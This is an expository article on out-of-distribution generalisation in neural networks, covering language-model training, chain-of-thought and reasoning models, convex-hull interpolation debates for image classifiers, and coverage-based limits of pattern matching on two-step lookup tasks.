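# Out-of-distribution generalisation in pattern-predicting networks, and whether it amounts to reasoning

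## How pattern predictors are trained and what lies outside their training

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a model's ability to give correct outputs for inputs that differ systematically from its training examples. Most recent work on it in machine learning concerns neural networks. These are pattern predictors, which are models fitted to examples so that they output what is likely to go with a new input.

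Prediction from patterns easily explains good results on inputs close to the training data. Correct answers to problems that look new are harder to explain, and performance on such problems is uneven. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, pointed out that AI systems had won medals at international mathematics competitions while remaining unreliable at adding two long numbers. Some researchers conclude from the successes that the networks reason. Others think the networks are pattern matching, or answering by resemblance to known cases, on a scale large enough to pass for reasoning. Much of the disagreement depends on what the training data contained, so it helps to know how training works.

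### Fitting by example

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training starts with random parameters and changes them a little at a time so that the formula's outputs better match a set of examples. Examples for a language model are easy to get because any text supplies them. Software cuts the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and at every position the network outputs a probability for each token that might come next.

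Given "The cat" from the sentence "The cat sat", an untrained network spreads its probability almost evenly over tens of thousands of tokens, so "sat" gets very little. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. If "sat" had a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6; at 0.5 it is about 0.7, and at 1 it is zero. The training program then uses calculus to find, for every parameter, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss. It makes all these changes at once and moves on to the next stretch of text, without using any explicit information about cats or grammar or checking whether the text is true.

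*microgpt*, by the AI researcher Karpathy, is a small but complete example, a 200-line program that trains on about 32,000 first names. Its tokens are the 26 letters plus a marker for the start and end of a name, and it has 4,192 parameters. Over 1,000 training steps, the loss falls from about 3.3, the value for blind guessing among 27 tokens, to about 2.37. This amounts to giving the right token a probability of roughly 9%, compared with 4% for guessing. The model still predicts poorly, but well enough to produce plausible names such as "karia". Large models use the same training loop on far more text. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives a figure of 5.93 trillion tokens for the first and largest training stage of the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, a language model whose makers published its data and training methods.

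### Chains of thought and reasoning models

A trained language model writes text one token at a time. The software picks a token according to the network's probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again on the longer input. For example, "The cat" becomes "The cat sat". The network's parameters stay fixed throughout.

This loop lets a model use its own output as working notes. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave large models a prompt containing a few worked examples with intermediate steps, and the models then wrote similar steps, called a chain of thought, for new questions. A survey, *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), reproduces the standard example, in which Roger has five tennis balls and buys two more cans. The worked answer notes the five balls he started with, works out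 how many the cans hold, and then adds. By the time the model has to produce the total, the numbers to be added are already in its input, so one hard prediction has become several easy ones. Eight such examples were enough for Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, to reach the best score at the time on a set of school word problems.

Prompting of this kind relies on chains that a model can already produce. A reasoning model is a language model with further training, usually by reward for correct answers, to write long chains of thought. The Chinese company DeepSeek described an influential version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its experimental model R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts at each question. A simple rule checked each final answer, and a second rule gave credit for putting the reasoning and the answer in their proper places. DeepSeek put no constraint on the content of the reasoning. The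 training program then compared each attempt with its group:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, ignoring the format credit. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens of the correct attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable. If all 16 attempts are correct, there is no difference in reward to learn from. For this reason, the makers of Olmo 3 removed questions that their model already solved too often, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026).

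R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew much longer and came to include frequent checking and backtracking. DeepSeek had supplied no examples of reasoning at this stage, though the model's original training text presumably contained many examples of people checking their work. Its chains of thought were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Later recipes tend to combine methods. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes training first on worked examples, then on preferred and rejected answers, and then with rewards for answers that a program can check.

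Karpathy describes reward training as still training on documents, but ones made of the model's own tokens. This makes it harder to establish what a reasoning model has or has not seen, because the model generated part of its training text and few outsiders can inspect that part.

### What "out of distribution" means

The training distribution is the range of inputs, with their frequencies, from which the training examples come. An input is out of distribution if it comes from a different range or a different mix. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, made the difference measurable. Their discrepancy Δ is the largest gap between the probabilities that the training and test distributions assign to any one set of examples. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with nothing in common. They then proved a bound that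 holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here B is the largest possible loss and n is the number of training examples. When Δ is small, good performance in training has to carry over. But the loss can never exceed B, so once Δ reaches one half, the inequality holds for every model. Two-digit sums and three-digit sums have no inputs in common, so Δ equals 1 and the bound allows failure without predicting it. Zhao and colleagues also hypothesise that the discrepancy governs whether chains of thought succeed. This stronger claim has to rest on their experiments, not on the theorem.

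Much of the older theory did not address inputs beyond the training range. *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization* (2024) notes that a long line of work assumed every test input could have appeared in training, though with a different frequency. Whether an input lies beyond the training range depends on how one describes the data.

Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained a tiny language model, modelled on Karpathy's program, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, written in the form 49+07=056. It got 92% of them right, but only 0.02% of true three-digit sums without a carry into the hundreds, such as 241+320. Those sums are new as strings of characters but not as column addition, because the two-digit sums had already used all 200 column rules (ten digits, times ten digits, times carry or no carry). Shintani then rewrote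 the two-digit sums with extra zeros, as in 049+007=0056. Accuracy was 0.08% even though the numbers and the arithmetic were the same, so a digit's position in the string affected this network's answers more than its place value did.

The system in *MRKL Systems* (2022) used a language model only to extract the numbers from a question and left the arithmetic to a calculator, so the test measured only how well the model read the question. After training on numbers written in digits, it got 15.6% right on numbers written in words, but after training on words, it got 98.7% right on digits. Zhao and colleagues' discrepancy is by definition the same in both directions, so distance from the training data cannot fully explain the difference in accuracy. What the network learned from the data also matters.

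Researchers can list everything a tiny model was trained on, but nobody can do this for a model trained on much of the web. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that handle images and text, says the boundary of such training data is ill-defined and treats it as relative to the particular model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model may look robust merely because a test resembles its training data. One remedy is to study small models with known training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a model, letter by letter, on machine-written children's stories that should contain no misspellings, then tested it on stories with added typos, which were almost certainly new to it. However, a result about a small model may not hold for a large one.

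### Four kinds of novelty

Researchers classify these shifts differently. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) found six main types of generalisation in research on language alone, while Zhao and colleagues use three categories: task, length and format. Four categories are enough here: new combinations, greater length, changed format and wholly new elements.

Compositional generalisation is the correct handling of familiar parts in a new arrangement. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports a test of it. The most biased training data tied particular tokens to particular roles in a rule, and the test reversed the assignment. Models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed after such training, as one would expect if they had learned which tokens usually fill which roles. Models with larger vocabularies passed at every level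 of bias, apparently because more varied data made the rule itself easier to learn than the usual roles of each token.

Longer inputs contain more of the same elements, such as digits, steps or words. Bie and colleagues found that leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, lost accuracy as the numbers to be added grew longer. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), models trained only on addition failed just past their training length, but models also trained on related tasks with longer inputs could add longer numbers, often up to the length used in the related task.

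Changing a problem's format changes how it looks but not the problem itself. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) found that GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers with 46% accuracy when they were written in digits, 39% in ordinary words and 17% in words with alternating capitals. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) found that models did best with commas between groups of three digits and a point before the decimals, and much worse with a thin space and a decimal comma, as is common in France. A few examples in the prompt raised performance by 20 to 60%. So the models could often do the arithmetic, but the unfamiliar notation made them less accurate.

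Wholly new elements are symbols or operations absent from training. *Semantic Deception* (2025) rewrites easy additions in invented symbols and supplies a dictionary for translating them back. Without the dictionary, no human or machine could solve the problems, so a failure would prove nothing.

Many tests change several things at once. A three-digit sum is longer than a two-digit one, shifts every digit to a new position and needs an answer with more digits. When a model fails on it, the score alone doesn't show which change caused the failure, so Shintani tested the extra zeros separately.

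### Reasoning and the evidence of correct answers

A working definition of reasoning is reaching a conclusion through steps that support one another. The survey *Beyond Accuracy* (2024) similarly defines it as drawing conclusions from available information, and distinguishes how a system reaches its answers from how often they are right. Philosophers and AI researchers dispute the exact conditions. In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) argues that language models do not meet the usual definitions, because they are trained to reproduce regularities in text, which does not guarantee logical consistency. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues instead that successfully imitating step-by-step thought is reasoning.

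On either view, a correct output does not show which process produced it. A stored table of 10,000 answers and the method of carrying would both get every two-digit sum right, so only sums outside the table can distinguish them. Testing on two-digit sums held out of training at random rules out a plain table but not much else, since Shintani found that the remaining 80% still contained every column rule needed for the held-out sums. Success on sums further from the training data rules out more explanations but still leaves more than one.

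A model's written chain of thought can be unsound even when its final answer is right, and a reward that checks only the answer gives a lucky guess the same credit as a proof. In *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mathematics graduate students graded solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models of early 2025, to 146 competition problems. The final answer was right in 80.1% of cases, but the written reasoning was sound in only 39.7%. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models got 13 of 31 answers right, and the graders accepted the reasoning for none of them. Common faults included guessing a general pattern from a few examples. The grading was strict, since one unjustified step was enough to fail a solution, and newer models may well do better.

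Sound steps in a chain of thought would not settle whether the model is reasoning either, because its answer may not depend on them. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the final answer often stayed the same after researchers corrupted or deleted parts of the chain.

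## Image classifiers and the meaning of interpolation

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and outputs a probability for each label on a fixed list, such as the ten digits. Good classifiers label most new pictures correctly. Sceptics usually explain this by saying that classifiers interpolate, filling in answers between training pictures they have already fitted, and would fail if they had to extrapolate. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that this cannot be right, because almost every new picture lies outside the region that the training pictures enclose. Much of the dispute that followed was about what it means for one picture to lie between others.

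### Weighted averages of pictures

The convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them, with non-negative weights that sum to one. In a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Convex-hull interpolation is prediction at a point inside the hull, and Balestriero and colleagues counted prediction at any other point as extrapolation. A set of images has a hull because each image is a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point. A handwritten digit from the standard MNIST collection has 28 × 28 pixels, so it is a point in 784 dimensions.

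Convex hulls tend to enclose very little of the space in high dimensions. Ruis, in a blog post explaining the paper, starts with a square of side 1 inside a square of side 3, which covers 1/9 of the area. A cube of side 1 fills 1/27 of a cube of side 3. In 30 dimensions the share would be about one part in 200 trillion, even though the small cube would have more than a billion corners to serve as training points.

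The paper's main theorem, which Bárány and Füredi published in 1988, concerns N training points and one new point, all falling at random and uniformly within a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the probability that the new point is inside the hull goes to zero if

N < 2^(d/2) / d

For d = 30 the threshold is 32,768 / 30, or about 1,100 points. For d = 100 it is about 10^13, far more than any collection of labelled pictures. The theorem describes a limit, so it gives no exact probability at 30 dimensions. It also assumes that points are spread evenly through a ball, which real pictures are not. Having more points than the threshold doesn't guarantee that a new one falls inside, as the paper's measurements show.

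For these, Balestriero and colleagues used ResNet-18, an image network that had trained on the million photographs of the ImageNet collection and that encodes each picture as 512 numbers, or features. They selected 10, 20 or 30 features at random and computed the share of test pictures inside the hull of the training pictures:

| Pictures | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
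| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Each training set had at least 50,000 pictures, far above the threshold of 1,100. Using all 512 features could not have raised the shares of new pictures inside the hull, since a point that is a weighted average of training points in all 512 features is also one in any 30 of them. Training the network had not generally brought new pictures inside the hull either. With 30 features, the share of new ImageNet pictures inside the hull was 3% for an untrained copy of the network and 22% for a random mixture of the pixels.

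Balestriero and colleagues concluded that current models extrapolate nearly all the time, and that whether a picture lies inside the hull of the training data is therefore a poor guide to how well a model generalises. Their test pictures came from the same collections as the training pictures, so they were in distribution by the usual definition, and high accuracy on pictures outside the hull is not evidence of out-of-distribution generalisation.

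*Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (Yousefzadeh and Mollick, 2021) also found that every test picture was outside the hull, though not very far outside. In CIFAR-10, the distances ranged from 1% to 27% of the hull's diameter. When Yousefzadeh and Mollick replaced each test picture with the nearest point on the hull, a network's accuracy dropped from above 90% to 33%. The replacements were mostly vague blends that a person would also struggle to label. Yousefzadeh and Mollick take this result as support for the view that classification requires extrapolation, but the result also suggests that a weighted average of pixels poorly describes what lies between two pictures.

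### A circle and its neighbours

The problem is easiest to see on a circle. Suppose the training data are 36 points spaced 10° apart on a circle of radius 1, and the new point is at 5°. Measured by angle, it is halfway between its neighbours at 0° and 10°. In the plane, however, the hull of the training data is a 36-sided polygon. The side between those neighbours is cos 5°, or about 0.996, from the centre, so the new point is outside the hull by about 0.004. More training points would shrink this gap but never close it. By the hull definition, a network would be extrapolating at every new point on the circle, even if it only averaged the answers for the two nearest neighbours.

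Balestriero and colleagues had sampled points from a one-dimensional curve that wound through several dimensions, and found that the number of samples needed for a given chance of a new point landing inside their hull still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the curve spanned. That is correct about hulls, but it doesn't answer critics who use "interpolation" more loosely to mean prediction from similar training examples, where the network may itself have learned what counts as similar. On the circle, the relevant similarity is closeness in angle.

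A point that looks close to the training data can also be far from it under a different description. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, recounts an experiment by the psychologist Gary Marcus, who used only even numbers to train a small network to output whatever number it received. The network worked for nearby even numbers but gave nonsense for odd ones. Although 7 lies between 6 and 8 on the number line, every even number ends in 0 in binary and every odd number ends in 1. If the network receives binary digits, its training data never included a number ending in 1.

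### Chollet's learned surfaces

The best-known version of the loose sense comes from the AI researcher François Chollet. His 2017 Keras blog post *The limitations of deep learning* describes each layer of a network as a smooth geometric transformation and compares the whole chain of layers to uncrumpling a ball of paper. Crumpling makes distant parts of the sheet touch, and flattening it separates them again, so that points that are close together are also close along the paper.

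The 2025 edition of Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* illustrates interpolation with images of digits. Almost none of the possible 784-pixel images look like a digit, and those that do form a thin, connected surface, or manifold. One can morph any digit into any other through a series of images that all look more or less like digits, but averaging the pixels of two digits usually doesn't produce a valid digit. On this account, a trained network has approximately flattened the surface, and it handles a new digit by relating it to its neighbours on that surface.

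Chollet calls this local generalisation and contrasts it with the extreme generalisation of people, who can use physics to land a rocket on the moon in a few attempts at most, where a network would need thousands of trial launches. In the 2017 post, he inferred that deep learning could not program, or do anything else that requires reasoning, however much data it had. That forecast was wrong about programming, since language models now write large working programs from descriptions. The textbook still tells readers to expect nothing beyond "crude interpolation", and Chollet went on to design the ARC-AGI benchmarks to test for more. The forecast may have failed because networks can do more than the geometric account allows, or because their training data covers programming far more densely than seemed possible in 2017.

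Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, looked for such surfaces inside classifiers trained on MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 photographs. The last hidden layer of each classifier encoded a picture as 128 numbers. A second network, an autoencoder, compressed these to 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and then reconstructed all 128. Bonnasse-Gahot fed the reconstructions back into the classifier to see whether its accuracy held up, which would show that the compression had kept the information needed for classification. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to maintain accuracy, and in those few dimensions the vast majority of test pictures lay inside the training hull.

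Balestriero and colleagues had already given a reason to distrust hulls computed after compression. They used eight popular methods to reduce the corners of an eight-dimensional cube to two dimensions. Each corner is outside the hull of the others, but in the resulting plots many wrongly appeared to lie among the rest. Bonnasse-Gahot's check on accuracy partly answers this objection by showing that the classifier could do without the discarded detail, though it does not show that the hull in the compressed space is the right one to use.

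Another of Bonnasse-Gahot's results avoids this problem. With 16 numbers in the bottleneck, only about half of the test pictures were inside the hull, so hull membership could be compared with distance to the nearest training picture as a predictor of correct labelling. Distance was the better predictor, and hull membership was unreliable. Correctly labelled pictures were also closer to the training data in the original 128 numbers, before any compression, and this difference was larger in better networks. The exception, on some measures of distance, was a group of networks that labelled photographs poorly. So the most accurate classifiers depended more on closeness to familiar examples, as we would expect if they were interpolating in the loose sense. But the networks were small and the two picture collections were easy, so the result may not hold for large networks.

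Freeborn thinks both sides are probably right, because most predictions can be extrapolation from the hull and, at the same time, close to interpolation on the learned surface. Freeborn also treats the argument as a proxy for one about whether networks understand what they classify.

### How dense samples imitate a rule

A network that only relates new inputs to old ones can still appear to have learned a rule. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, trained a network with about 180,600 adjustable weights on 10,000 points from a sine wave, with inputs between −5 and 5. It predicted new points in that range as well as the sine formula did. When they tested it on inputs from −15 to 15, its predictions outside the training range bore little relation to the wave.

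The imitation was so good because the samples were so close together. Suppose that the 10,000 samples were evenly spaced and that neighbouring points were joined with straight lines. The error between two samples a distance h apart is at most h²/8 times the largest second derivative of the curve, which is 1 for a sine wave. With h about 0.001, the error stays below about one ten-millionth, so no test inside the sampled range could realistically distinguish this method from knowledge of the formula. With only 11 samples, h is 1 and the error can reach 0.125, an eighth of the height of the wave. Beyond the last sample there is no such limit on the error.

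Hasson and colleagues then trained the same network on 30,000 points from an arbitrary curve generated by a random walk. It predicted new points on that curve too, although there was no simple rule to find. In their view, anything like a sine function found inside the first network would be a by-product of the data they had trained it on.

Hasson and colleagues' real-world example is FaceNet, a face-recognition network from 2015. It turns 145,200 pixel values into 128 numbers and is trained to place pictures of the same person close together and pictures of different people far apart. Two photographs of one person in different light may share few pixel values and still end up close together, so the network has learned a kind of similarity that suits the task. It trained on 200 million pictures of 8 million people and then recognised people who were not among them, scoring 95–99% on common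 benchmarks. Hasson and colleagues attribute this to a training set so large and varied that almost any new face has close neighbours in it. They expect a network of the same design to do badly on East Asian faces if its training set leaves them out, because that region of its learned space would be nearly empty.

Interpolation needs dense samples, and the labels must follow some regularity that neighbouring pictures share. Networks can fit randomly shuffled labels, but they then do no better than chance on new pictures. The surface must also have few dimensions, because ten samples along each dimension come to 10,000 samples in four dimensions, 100 million in eight and 10^784 in the 784 dimensions of a digit's raw pixels. If Bonnasse-Gahot's estimate of four to eight dimensions is about right, ordinary training sets can cover digits reasonably well.

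Hasson and colleagues argue that brains learn in much the same way, and that many human abilities that people attribute to rules are interpolation over rich experience. They make an exception for mathematics, logic and the search for general laws, which seemed to them beyond models of this kind. They still think these abilities must arise from the same substrate, but leave open how.

### Beyond the samples

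Work from 2026 describes more precisely how networks fail outside the range of their samples. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass positive values on and turn negative ones into zero. Freeborn explains that such a network computes a function made of flat pieces joined at their edges. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) fits networks of this kind to the curve x² between −3 and 3. More data moves the pieces into better positions inside this range, but outside it the network extends the last piece. If that piece followed the slope of the curve at 3, which is 6, the network would output 51 for an input of 10, where the right answer is 100. Nothing about the output would mark it as a guess, because the network performs the same operation on familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

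Extrapolation is sometimes possible. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves guarantees for learning functions beyond the range of the data, within a region whose size depends on how smooth the function is. These results suit physical quantities that vary smoothly better than picture labels, which change abruptly between classes. A sine wave is extremely smooth, so Hasson and colleagues' network presumably failed because of the way it extended its fit.

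Changing how the input is described can remove the problem. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) trained a network on sin(x) between −π and π, and its predictions levelled off outside that range. An identical network that received the pair (sin x, cos x) instead of x had a relative error below 1% outside the range. The pair maps each x to a point on a circle, with x and x + 2π at the same point, so every new input was close to a training input. The researchers had supplied the periodicity, and one of the two inputs was already the answer. The experiment shows that a good description of the input can greatly improve extrapolation, but not that a network would find one unaided.

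A mathematical result seems at first to settle the matter in favour of interpolation. In 2020 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos showed that one can write the output of any model that learns by gradient descent, the step-by-step lowering of the loss, as a sum over its training examples. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extended the formula to training on small random batches, which is how people train real networks. In the original version, for an input x and N training examples,

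final output(x) = initial output(x) − (1/N) Σₙ ∫ K(x, xₙ) · eₙ dt

The integral runs over all of training. K(x, xₙ) measures how similar x is to the training example xₙ. It is large when the parameter changes that most affect the output for xₙ also affect the output for x in the same direction, so two pictures with very different pixels can count as similar. K also changes during training. The term eₙ is the rate at which the loss on xₙ changes with the output, and it normally shrinks as the model fits xₙ. Each training example therefore contributes a correction, which is larger when the example resembles x and when the model was still getting it wrong.

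The extended version requires smooth networks, which excludes those with ReLU units. A larger problem is that the formula holds for every input, whether the answer is right or wrong. It would apply equally to Shintani's small network, which failed on three-digit sums, and to one that had learned to carry digits correctly. If any similarity a network might learn is allowed, every success counts as interpolation and the claim explains nothing. To test the claim, researchers have to choose a measure of similarity first and then use it to predict where errors will occur. Bonnasse-Gahot's distances were used this way for digits, and a measure called coverage is used this way for two-step lookup tasks.

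## Two-step lookup tasks and the reach of pattern matching

The concept of coverage comes from *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2026), which defines pattern matching exactly for short sequences of tokens. The definition depends only on the training data, so a program can list which new inputs pattern matching could get right before anyone trains a network.

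Their main task chains two lookups. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, give an everyday example, the year in which Barack's wife was born. One lookup turns "Barack" and "wife" into "Michelle", and another turns "Michelle" and "born" into 1964. In general, three input tokens determine the output:

t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

In training, the network sees the three tokens and t, but never the intermediate result f₁(x₁, x₂), which is Michelle in the example.

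### Interchangeable fragments

Suppose a learner has seen the outputs p, q, r, s and u in this table. Dashes and question marks stand for combinations missing from its training data, and it has to fill in the question marks.

| First two tokens | x₃ = 1 | x₃ = 2 | x₃ = 3 | x₃ = 4 | x₃ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | p | q | r | – | – |
| (c, d) | p | q | ? | s | – |
| (e, g) | – | – | ? | s | – |
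| (h, j) | – | – | ? | – | u |

The pairs (a, b) and (c, d) give the same outputs in contexts 1 and 2. A learner that treats them as interchangeable can look up (a, b, 3) and answer r for (c, d, 3), without representing f₁. The pair (e, g) never appears in the same context as (a, b), but it agrees with (c, d) in context 4, so two substitutions lead from (e, g, 3) to (a, b, 3). The data don't connect (h, j) to any of the other pairs, so the learner can only guess, even if f₁ gives (h, j) the same intermediate result as (a, b).

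Chang and colleagues call two fragments of an input functionally k-equivalent if both appear in at least k shared contexts in the training data and give the same output in every context they share there. The substitution graph has a point for every possible input, and a line joins two inputs if swapping a fragment for an equivalent one turns one input into the other. The k-coverage of the training data is the set of inputs connected to a training example by a chain of lines. Pattern matching is generalisation by such swaps, so it cannot reach inputs outside the coverage.

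The number k sets how much evidence the learner requires. At k = 1, the coverage includes both (c, d, 3) and (e, g, 3). At k = 2 it includes only (c, d, 3), and at k = 3 it includes neither. A higher k makes coincidental matches less likely. If there are 50 tokens and f₂ is random, two pairs with different intermediate results have a 1 in 50 chance of agreeing in a given context, but a 1 in 2,500 chance of agreeing in two given contexts.

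### Networks trained on random tables

Chang and colleagues filled both lookup tables at random, so that a network could rely on little except substitution. With 50 tokens, each table has 2,500 entries. They used only 70% of the entries in each table and drew the training examples from the roughly 61,000 inputs this allowed. Most of the networks were versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, trained from scratch. The standard version had 96 million parameters.

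Accuracy stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, on inputs that needed a table entry missing from training, however long training lasted. No learner could have done better, since the entries of a random table carry no information about one another. This result shows that the task had no shortcut around the missing entries, but it isn't evidence of a weakness in the networks.

New combinations of familiar entries are more informative. With 5,000 training examples, the coverage at k = 1 included every such test input, so a learner that needed only one shared context would have got them all right. Real networks needed more shared contexts. Chang and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 examples and sorted the test inputs by the largest k at which each was still covered. Accuracy rose much sooner on inputs with more supporting contexts, and it lagged on those with the fewest even after very long training.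 All these inputs were equally in distribution by the usual definition, so one could not have predicted from it which ones would be hard for the network.

The network developed similar internal representations for interchangeable pairs. Chang and colleagues used cosine similarity to measure how much more alike the vectors were for pairs with the same intermediate result than for other pairs. The difference peaked at 0.28 for inputs covered only at k below 3, 0.43 at k = 3 and 0.50 above that. It was zero for inputs outside the coverage. When they replaced these vectors with ones from another input, the answer tended to change to match, so the network was using this grouping of pairs.

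The network had therefore built something that works as an intermediate result without being shown one. That is more than people usually mean by pattern matching. The logit lens, a common tool that translates a network's vectors into the tokens they most resemble, did not reveal these intermediate results. Chang and colleagues could make them visible by using the same table for both steps and adding examples of the single lookup.

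### How much data full coverage takes

Chang and colleagues also proved how the necessary amount of data grows with the number of tokens, n. Suppose that a learner generalises to everything in its k-coverage and that its training examples are a uniform random sample. For large n, it will very probably get every new combination of familiar entries right once the number of examples N exceeds roughly

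n^c, where c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

This ignores logarithmic factors. The exponent c is 2 for k = 1 and 2.25 for k = 2, and it approaches 2.5 as the learner requires more evidence. For k of 2 or more, they proved that on some two-step tasks a training set larger than n² but smaller than n^c will very probably be too small.

The exponent follows from a rough count. There are n³ possible inputs, so each one appears in training with probability p = N/n³. Two given pairs both appear in a given context with probability p², so across n contexts they share np² on average. When np² is small, the chance that they share at least k contexts is roughly (np²)^k. About n pairs have the same intermediate result, so the data connect a typical pair to about n(np²)^k partners. If this number is well below 1, many pairs have no such partner, like (h, j) in the table. Setting it equal to 1 and solving for N gives n^(2.5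 − 0.5/k).

At k = 2, doubling the number of tokens multiplies the data needed by about 4.8 and the number of possible inputs by eight. The learner therefore needs a smaller share of the possible inputs as the number of tokens grows, but the absolute amount of data still rises steeply.

Chang and colleagues measured the exponent by finding the smallest training set with which a network got 99% of new combinations right within 100 passes through the data after mastering its training examples. With 50 to 200 tokens, the exponent was 2.13 for a model with 68 million parameters, 2.26 for one with 96 million and 2.28 for one with 1.5 billion, so a roughly twentyfold increase in size did not slow the growth in the data needed. Mamba, a network of a different design, had an exponent of 2.00.

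These figures agree with the theorem, but the test isn't very strict. Nobody knows what value of k describes a real network, so any exponent from 2 to just under 2.5 would have fitted. The number of tokens also varied only fourfold. The exponents varied more on a task that combines the results of two separate lookups, where Chang and colleagues measured 2.47 for the smallest model and 2.17 for the largest.

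### One variable on two paths

Suppose the price of an order depends on the parcel's size and on the warehouse that sends it, and that the product and the customer's city determine the warehouse. Two orders from the same warehouse are then interchangeable. If the city also sets a tax, they are interchangeable only when the customers live in the same city. The general form is

t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₂, x₃)

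Chang and colleagues call this path ambiguity, because x₂ affects the output both directly and through the intermediate result. This ambiguity makes evidence scarce. With 50 tokens and 70% of the entries in use, a pair has about 35 interchangeable partners in the ordinary task, but fewer than one on average here.

The networks did badly on new combinations, as expected from the definition. They fell short of full accuracy even with 50,000 training examples, which covered most of the possible inputs, and neither the 1.5-billion-parameter model nor Mamba did noticeably better. One network reached 96% after 36,000 passes through the data. It had grouped its inputs by the combination of intermediate result and x₂, with almost no sign of a common group for each intermediate result.

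Chang and colleagues suggest that path ambiguity may partly explain why language models struggle with planning, where one fact can matter at several stages. However, random tables probably make the problem harder than it is in practice. In the random task, one could renumber the warehouses separately for each city and adjust f₂ to match without changing any output, so a learner can't tell from the data that two cities share a warehouse. Real taxes are usually a percentage that applies to orders from every warehouse, and a learner could exploit that regularity.

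Chain of thought solves part of the problem. When Chang and colleagues trained networks to write each intermediate result before the answer, the data requirement no longer grew faster for longer chains of lookups. The exponent of that growth fell from 2.58 to 1.76 for three lookups in a row, and was 1.80 for five.

Writing out the intermediate result also raised accuracy on the task with two paths, but accuracy remained lower than on the ordinary task after the same training. The networks' representations of the intermediate result still depended partly on x₂. Chang and colleagues suspect that the training data do too little to make the networks treat the same intermediate result alike across different values of x₂, because the final outputs differ.

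### Shared facts and reused layers

Some networks do generalise beyond their coverage, and Chang and colleagues name two mechanisms that could explain this. One is property-based generalisation, which uses a rule that holds for all inputs of a function. A learner that has worked out that order doesn't matter in addition can answer 5 + 3 after seeing 3 + 5, even if no shared context connects them. Language models often can't do the same with statements, and may fail on "B is A" after training on "A is B". Pattern matching can't fix this, because the forward statement gives no evidence about the reversed one.

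In shared-operator generalisation, a network reuses one operation at several steps. Both lookups in the question about Barack's wife use the same set of facts, so a fact the network learned in isolation could also serve as the second step. The experiments with random tables rule this out by using a separate table for each step.

Chang and colleagues describe their list of mechanisms as preliminary. Under their definition of pattern matching, any success outside the coverage counts as the result of another mechanism, so no such success could refute the boundary. Experiments can still establish whether a particular network succeeds outside the coverage, and how.

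In 2024, Wang and colleagues generated 40,000 random facts about 2,000 entities and trained a GPT-2-type network on all of them, together with two-step questions built from 95% of the facts. The other 5% appeared only as single facts. The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it correctly answered at most 9.2% of new questions built from the same 95%. After roughly 50 times as much training, it answered nearly all of them correctly, a delayed improvement known as grokking. On questions that combined two facts from the other 5%, it still scored zero after 2 million steps, even though the training data contained the facts needed to answer them.

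A network of the same design did generalise to unfamiliar facts when the task was to compare values such as ages, and say whether one entity was younger than, older than or the same age as another. Wang and colleagues traced the difference to where the network looked up its facts. GPT-2 is a transformer, which passes its input through a stack of layers, each with its own parameters. In the comparison task, the network retrieved both ages side by side in the lower layers and compared them in the upper ones. In the composition task, it had to find Michelle in the lower layers before it could look up her birth year in the upper ones. The upper layers therefore needed a second copy of the fact, and nothing in training rewarded storing one for facts that had never served as a second step.

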